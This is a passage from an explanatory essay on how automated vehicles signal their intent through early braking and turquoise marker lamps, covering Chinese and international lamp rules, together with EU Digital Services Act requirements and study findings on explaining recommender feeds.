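*t* is the time since the start, and *f*(*t*) is a weight that makes early moments count for more. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*, where *T* is how long the movement lasts. The predictability score is exp(−*C*) for the whole path, so the path with the lowest *C* is the most predictable.

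They tested the distinction online with 432 people, who watched a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm move toward one of two objects. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Their scores, which rewarded early correct answers, averaged 6.75 for the legible movement and 5.73 for the direct one. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Other viewers rated how well the movement matched what they had imagined. They rated the direct path 0.8 points higher overall on a seven-point scale, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected of HERB, all five described different paths. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object.

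The formula works only if the engineer and the observer have the same idea of a normal, efficient movement. Pedestrians have watched thousands of human drivers brake, so they probably agree more about what normal braking looks like than viewers agreed about the movements of the robot HERB. But they may not agree about how a driverless car brakes.

### Braking early and braking late

Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) has to stop 2 metres short of a crossing. If it starts braking 30 metres from the crossing, it has 28 metres to stop in and must decelerate at about 2.2 metres per second squared. If it starts at 15 metres, it has only 13 metres and must decelerate at about 4.7. Braking at the farther point also makes the car start slowing 1.35 seconds sooner, the time it takes to cover the 15 metres between the two points at full speed.

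The woman at the kerb is trying to work out which of two goals the car has, giving way or driving through. The formula needs a cost for each. Suppose she judges the cost of giving way by how hard the car would still have to brake to stop 2 metres short, and the cost of driving through by how hard it would have to accelerate to be back at 40 km/h at the crossing. Both costs are in metres per second squared, and she at first thinks the two goals are equally likely.

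| Time since the car was 30 m away | Early braking: distance left | Her estimate that it will give way | Late braking: distance left | Her estimate that it will give way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 50% | 30 m | 50% |
| 0.5 s | 25 m | 62% | 24 m | 37% |
| 1 s | 20 m | 75% | 19 m | 19% |
| 1.35 s | 17 m | 84% | 15 m | 7% |
| 2 s | 12 m | 96% | 9 m | 69% |
| 2.5 s | 9 m | over 99% | 5 m | over 99% |

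While the late car keeps its speed, her estimate that it will stop falls from 50%, because stopping gets harder with every metre. Just before the car brakes, she is almost sure that it will drive through, although the software may have decided much earlier to stop. She becomes 90% confident that the early car will stop after 1.6 seconds, when it is 15 metres away, and that the late car will stop after 2.2 seconds, when it is 7.5 metres away. Over the first three seconds, the early car has a legibility score of 0.73 and the late car 0.38.

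Her estimate also depends on what she believes beforehand. If she is at a zebra crossing and starts out 80% sure that the car will stop, her estimate after one second is 92% for the early car and 48% for the late one.

The percentages depend on the penalties chosen here. A real pedestrian also can't read a car's speed this precisely and needs a moment to notice that it is slowing, so her estimate will lag behind the table. But the early car does better for the first two seconds however heavily she weighs the penalties. The result also agrees with what Izquierdo and colleagues saw on a real crosswalk, where people stepped out while the car was further away if it braked gently.

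#### Exaggerated braking

The car could make its intention plainer still by braking harder than it needs to at first. If it brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared for one second from 30 metres, her estimate reaches 90% after that one second instead of after 1.6 seconds. The car can then ease off to about 1.6 metres per second squared and still stop in the right place. The harder braking jolts the passengers a little, and the car takes 0.9 seconds longer to stop.

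In experiments for *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa found that exaggerating a robot's movement helps observers only up to a point. Beyond that, observers become confused and less confident of the robot's intent, and some start to think that it is malfunctioning or pursuing some other goal. The formula can't predict this because it includes only a set list of goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the movement can be and look for the most legible path within that limit.

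A car that almost stopped 20 metres from a crossing and then crawled forward would probably exceed that ceiling. The pedestrian might conclude that it was parking, looking for an address or broken. Wang and colleagues point out that a car confuses the people around it when it seems to hesitate between giving way and going. Steady braking from 30 metres avoids that confusion, and pedestrians don't need to learn a code to understand it.

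### What early braking costs

A car that brakes early stops 5 seconds after passing the 30-metre mark, and one that brakes late stops after 3.7 seconds. A pedestrian who won't step out until the car has fully stopped therefore waits longer for the one that brakes early, even though braking early is more considerate.

If she acts on the car's movement, early braking can save the car from having to stop. Suppose she steps out when she is 90% sure, and needs 2.4 seconds to cross the car's lane. With the early car, she is out of the lane 4 seconds after the 30-metre mark, while the car is still rolling at about 8 km/h and can speed up again. With the late car, she clears the lane after 4.6 seconds, when the car has already stood still for almost a second. Lee and colleagues had suggested that automated vehicles could give way by slowing without stopping, and early braking makes that possible.

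Early braking loses time mainly on people who weren't going to cross. The software predicts what someone at the kerb will do less accurately from 30 metres than from 15. If it brakes for a man who is only waiting for a friend, and detects this 1.35 seconds later, the car has already slowed by 3 metres per second. If it regains that speed at 1.5 metres per second squared, the total delay is about 0.45 seconds. A car that brakes later would have detected that he was staying put in the same 1.35 seconds, without slowing down. On a shopping street with 20 such people, the car that brakes early arrives nine seconds later, and so does everyone behind it.

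Early braking also makes bluffing easier. A pedestrian who steps towards the kerb to test a late-braking car doesn't find out whether it will stop until it is frighteningly close. With an early-braking car, she finds out from a safe distance, so she has little to fear from the test and can make every passing car slow down. Tran and colleagues reviewed a General Motors patent for a system that responds to people who deliberately obstruct automated vehicles. The system could escalate from lights and sounds to taking another route or notifying the authorities. Notifying the authorities seems disproportionate if a pedestrian has only delayed the car by half a second.

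A simpler remedy is to make the car's braking depend on who has priority. At a zebra crossing the car has to give way anyway, so nobody who makes it slow down is exploiting it. Between crossings, the car could slow slightly until a pedestrian's intention is clearer, and brake early only when she starts to move towards the road. It can't wait until she steps onto the road, because by then it may not have enough distance left to stop.

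### Lamps that mark automated driving

A car's movement can show what the car will do, but can't easily show whether software is driving. Marker lamps are meant to show that, but most of the rules about them are voluntary or unfinished.

SAE International's recommended practice J3134 proposes turquoise lamps, according to *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* by Bryant Walker Smith, who writes about the law of automated driving. Carmakers don't have to follow it. Tran and colleagues also list two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a 2018 technical report and a 2025 specification, that give ergonomic guidance on how automated vehicles should communicate visually. Singapore is the only country in their review with a law in force on automated vehicles' signals. Its rules for trials, updated in 2024, cover distinctive lighting that shows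 when a vehicle is driving itself.

Mercedes uses turquoise lamps for its Level 3 system, which drives but can ask the human to take over. It was the first company in Germany approved to test them, according to Interia's *Turkusowe światła obowiązkiem w autach. Mają jedno konkretne zadanie*, a Polish news report. A UN forum on road safety recommends that Level 4 and 5 systems communicate their status clearly to other road users. The UN forum that writes vehicle regulations was still considering the subject when Smith wrote.

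#### China's ban and draft standard

China has moved fastest, after carmakers put signal lamps on cars that had only driver assistance. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, introduced blue exterior lamps in 2022 to show that its driver assistance was on, and other companies copied it. Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026) reports that the industry ministry barred the lamps on new vehicles from July 27, 2026, apparently without affecting existing cars. China's lighting standard already had no provision for blue lamps. Caixin's *China Bans Assisted Driving Indicator Lights Amid Safety Concerns* (2026) links the ban to a wider effort against distracting designs on smart vehicles.

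On October 20, the ministry published a draft of a new mandatory lighting standard. Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026) sets out its main points:

- Cars with a system at Level 3 or higher may have marker lamps, which must be blue-green. Cars without one may not.
- The lamps must come on automatically when the system starts driving and stay on while it drives.
- They must stay dark at Level 2 and below, and the driver can't switch them on or off by hand.

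The draft is open for comment until December 19, 2026, and would apply from January 1, 2028, according to *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标，拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. As of early December 2026, it is still a proposal and could change. The trade publication Driving Vision News reported that the draft of an earlier Chinese lamp standard also included a turquoise lamp, and that the final text left it out.

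China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4 systems takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online list of Chinese rules. If both dates hold, companies will have to meet safety rules for cars with these systems six months before there is a lighting standard for marking them.

### Should a driverless car be marked?

The case for a lamp is strongest when somebody is sitting in the driver's seat. Smith describes a police officer, pedestrian or driver who sees a person sleeping or playing video games in a moving car and wonders whether that person should be paying attention. A reliable lamp would let them tell. It would have helped people like the interviewee whose car was hit by a Tesla with a sleeping driver, because they could have recognized an unlit car with a sleeping driver as an emergency.

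Wang Yu of the China Productivity Promotion Centre Association, quoted in 每日经济新闻, thinks the turquoise lamp should show who is responsible, not display the car's features. On that view, a Level 2 car shouldn't have one, since its driver is responsible throughout. Smith reaches the same conclusion because nobody can rely on the colour if any car shows it when no automated system is driving. In a Chinese shopping mall, he saw turquoise lamps on several makers' cars that had only driver assistance.

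The case against marking rests largely on how other drivers react. After the July ban, the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute said that other drivers were more likely to cut off cars with blue lamps or follow them closely. Zeng Qinglin, who runs the car brand Yijing, said that drivers who see the lamp cut in on purpose because they assume the system will brake. People who step out in front of driverless taxis reason the same way, but here the sudden braking startles the car's own driver. The institute and Zeng also objected to the lamps' brightness. On many cars, the blue lamps were built into the turn signals, which sometimes glowed blue.

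These claims come from officials and an executive, and Sixth Tone's report includes no figures from either. The lamps were also on Level 2 cars. People may cut in on a marked Level 4 taxi just as often, but it has no human driver to startle, and it can be programmed to leave room. The argument against marking applies more strongly to Level 3 cars, where somebody may have to take over shortly after another driver has cut in.

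A lamp is less useful on a driverless taxi with an empty front seat. Nearby pedestrians can often see that the seat is empty, and in daylight many recognise the sensors on the roof. At night or when the windows reflect light, they may see neither. The Stanford and Nottingham experiments also suggest that most people cross in front of a car that has clearly stopped, whoever they think is driving, so a lamp would rarely change what they do.

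People won't understand a lamp just because regulators have approved it. Smith thinks it unlikely that the public associates turquoise with automated driving. Pedestrians who don't know the code see a decorative light, which does little harm, but those who have half-learned it may think turquoise means "safe to cross". A short public campaign could teach the meaning, but only once the lamps mean the same thing on every car. This is a reason to ban them on Level 2 cars before many people have formed an idea of what they mean.

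### What lighting law does to other signals

Most of the displays researchers have tested would be hard to put on a production car, because vehicle lighting rules were written to keep lamps few and uniform. The American standard, FMVSS 108, specifies the colours of required lamps and forbids any extra lamp that makes them less effective. Canada has a similar standard. A designer who wants a light band on the front of a car has to show that it won't make the turn signals or brake lights harder to read.

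Rules for projections differ by region. A UN regulation allows only white symbols on the road, according to Tran and colleagues. China's newer lamp rules have no restricted list and allow projected signals. Driving Vision News expects this to lead to projected turn indicators there soon.

China's October draft would also bar lamps from showing expressive human or animal faces, or text outside illuminated logos. If regulators applied this to every exterior display, it would rule out the smiling face from Nottingham and the words "SLOWING" and "STOPPED" that people trusted in virtual reality. Some evidence supports banning the face, since people looked at it longer but did not trust it more than a plain symbol. The evidence gives less reason to ban text that describes what the car is doing.

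According to Tran and colleagues, researchers and carmakers propose many kinds of signals, companies put a few of them on cars, and regulators permit fewer still. They consider this filtering useful, and it fits their proposal for a shared minimum set of signals. Turn signals already have a shared minimum. Regulators fix their colour and flashing rate, but carmakers can use either a bulb or a strip that lights up from one end to the other.

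It is sensible to start with signals that are easy to specify and test, but these aren't necessarily the ones people most need. Regulators have begun with a lamp that shows who is driving, because its colour and position are easy to define. Most of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether the car had detected them and what it was about to do, and the lamp shows neither. Brake lights at the front of the car would give people some of this information, and a regulator could specify them just as easily.

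### What EU law requires of feeds

Platforms can label recommended videos without a regulator's approval, but in the European Union, the Digital Services Act of 2022 requires them to explain their recommender systems and offer some choice.

Article 27 covers online platforms, except those run by small companies. Their terms and conditions must set out, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems, including at least the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. The terms must also describe any options users have to change these parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from the feed.

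Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests. This version needn't be a chronological feed. When TikTok introduced its option for European users in 2023, the non-personalised For You page showed videos that were popular where the user lived and around the world.

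These rules would give the man with the clock videos only part of what he wants. Under Article 27 he would learn, for example, that viewing time counts for more than likes, but not why a particular video reached him on Tuesday. Under Article 38 he could turn off recommendations based on the software's guesses about him, but he would lose the ones he enjoys. The feed also couldn't take into account that he dismissed a clock video last week, because that requires keeping a record of his interests.

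#### Enforcement

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned paid verification badges, the platform's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not how X ranks posts. In February 2026, the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its highly personalised recommendations, infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications. That case is based on the Act's separate duty to assess and reduce risks.

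In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep to users' choice of feed and to make the option easy to find. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, had sued because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the one without profiling. Meta said it would appeal. A feed setting should stay in place until the user changes it, because users who are switched back without noticing may draw the wrong conclusions about both feeds.

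### What platforms offer at the post

Guo and Wei collected 210 labels, menus and other cues from six mobile apps and counted how many actions a user needs to reach each one. The cues show where platforms put their explanations and controls.

| Where the cue appears | Share of the 210 cues | Typical number of actions to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| On the post or advert | 18% | 0 |
| In a menu or information panel | 49% | 2 |
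| In settings | 24% | 4 |
| In help or policy pages | 9% | 5 |

Article 27 puts its main explanation in the terms and conditions, the place furthest from the post, and someone who wonders about a video while it is playing is unlikely to go there. For adverts, the Act requires platforms to label each one and give users direct access from the advert to information about why they are seeing it. Guo and Wei found that 36% of advertising cues appeared on the advert itself and 25% offered something to check, such as a history or a public archive. Both shares were at least three times as high as for recommendations, a difference they attribute partly to the longer history of advertising disclosure. Their counts don't test compliance with EU law, since apps differ between regions, but they suggest that platforms can put explanations beside a post when they have reason to.

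Most cues helped users understand something, but few let them check it or act on it. Of all the cues, 55% offered no direct action, 29% let users hide or reduce particular content, and 11% let them change their preferences more broadly. Of the cues that explained something, 83% gave users no way to verify the explanation. Guo and Wei expect a personalised reason to be harder to check than a plain label when users have no record to verify it against, even though they may find it more satisfying.

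Only two of the 114 cues about recommendations offered a way to dispute a decision, compared with nine of the 29 about moderation and similar enforcement. Users can often appeal when a post is removed, but when the ranking buries a post, they usually have nobody to appeal to and may not know that it happened.

Guo and Wei recommend that every control show what it will change and for how long. Few controls do this now. When someone presses "Not interested" under a clock video, the app could display: "We'll show fewer clock videos. Watching one to the end may bring them back. You've pressed this once; see your list or undo." This two-line message corrects the belief that one press ends a topic and gives the user a list to check the next time a clock video appears.

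A message like this has to be true and stay true after each update. If engineers reduce the weight of the button and nobody rewrites the text, the app will give users a false idea of how the feed works. Before each change to the ranking, a company could run the kind of test that Kaplan and colleagues ran with cloned TikTok accounts, and hold back the change or the wording if the two no longer match.
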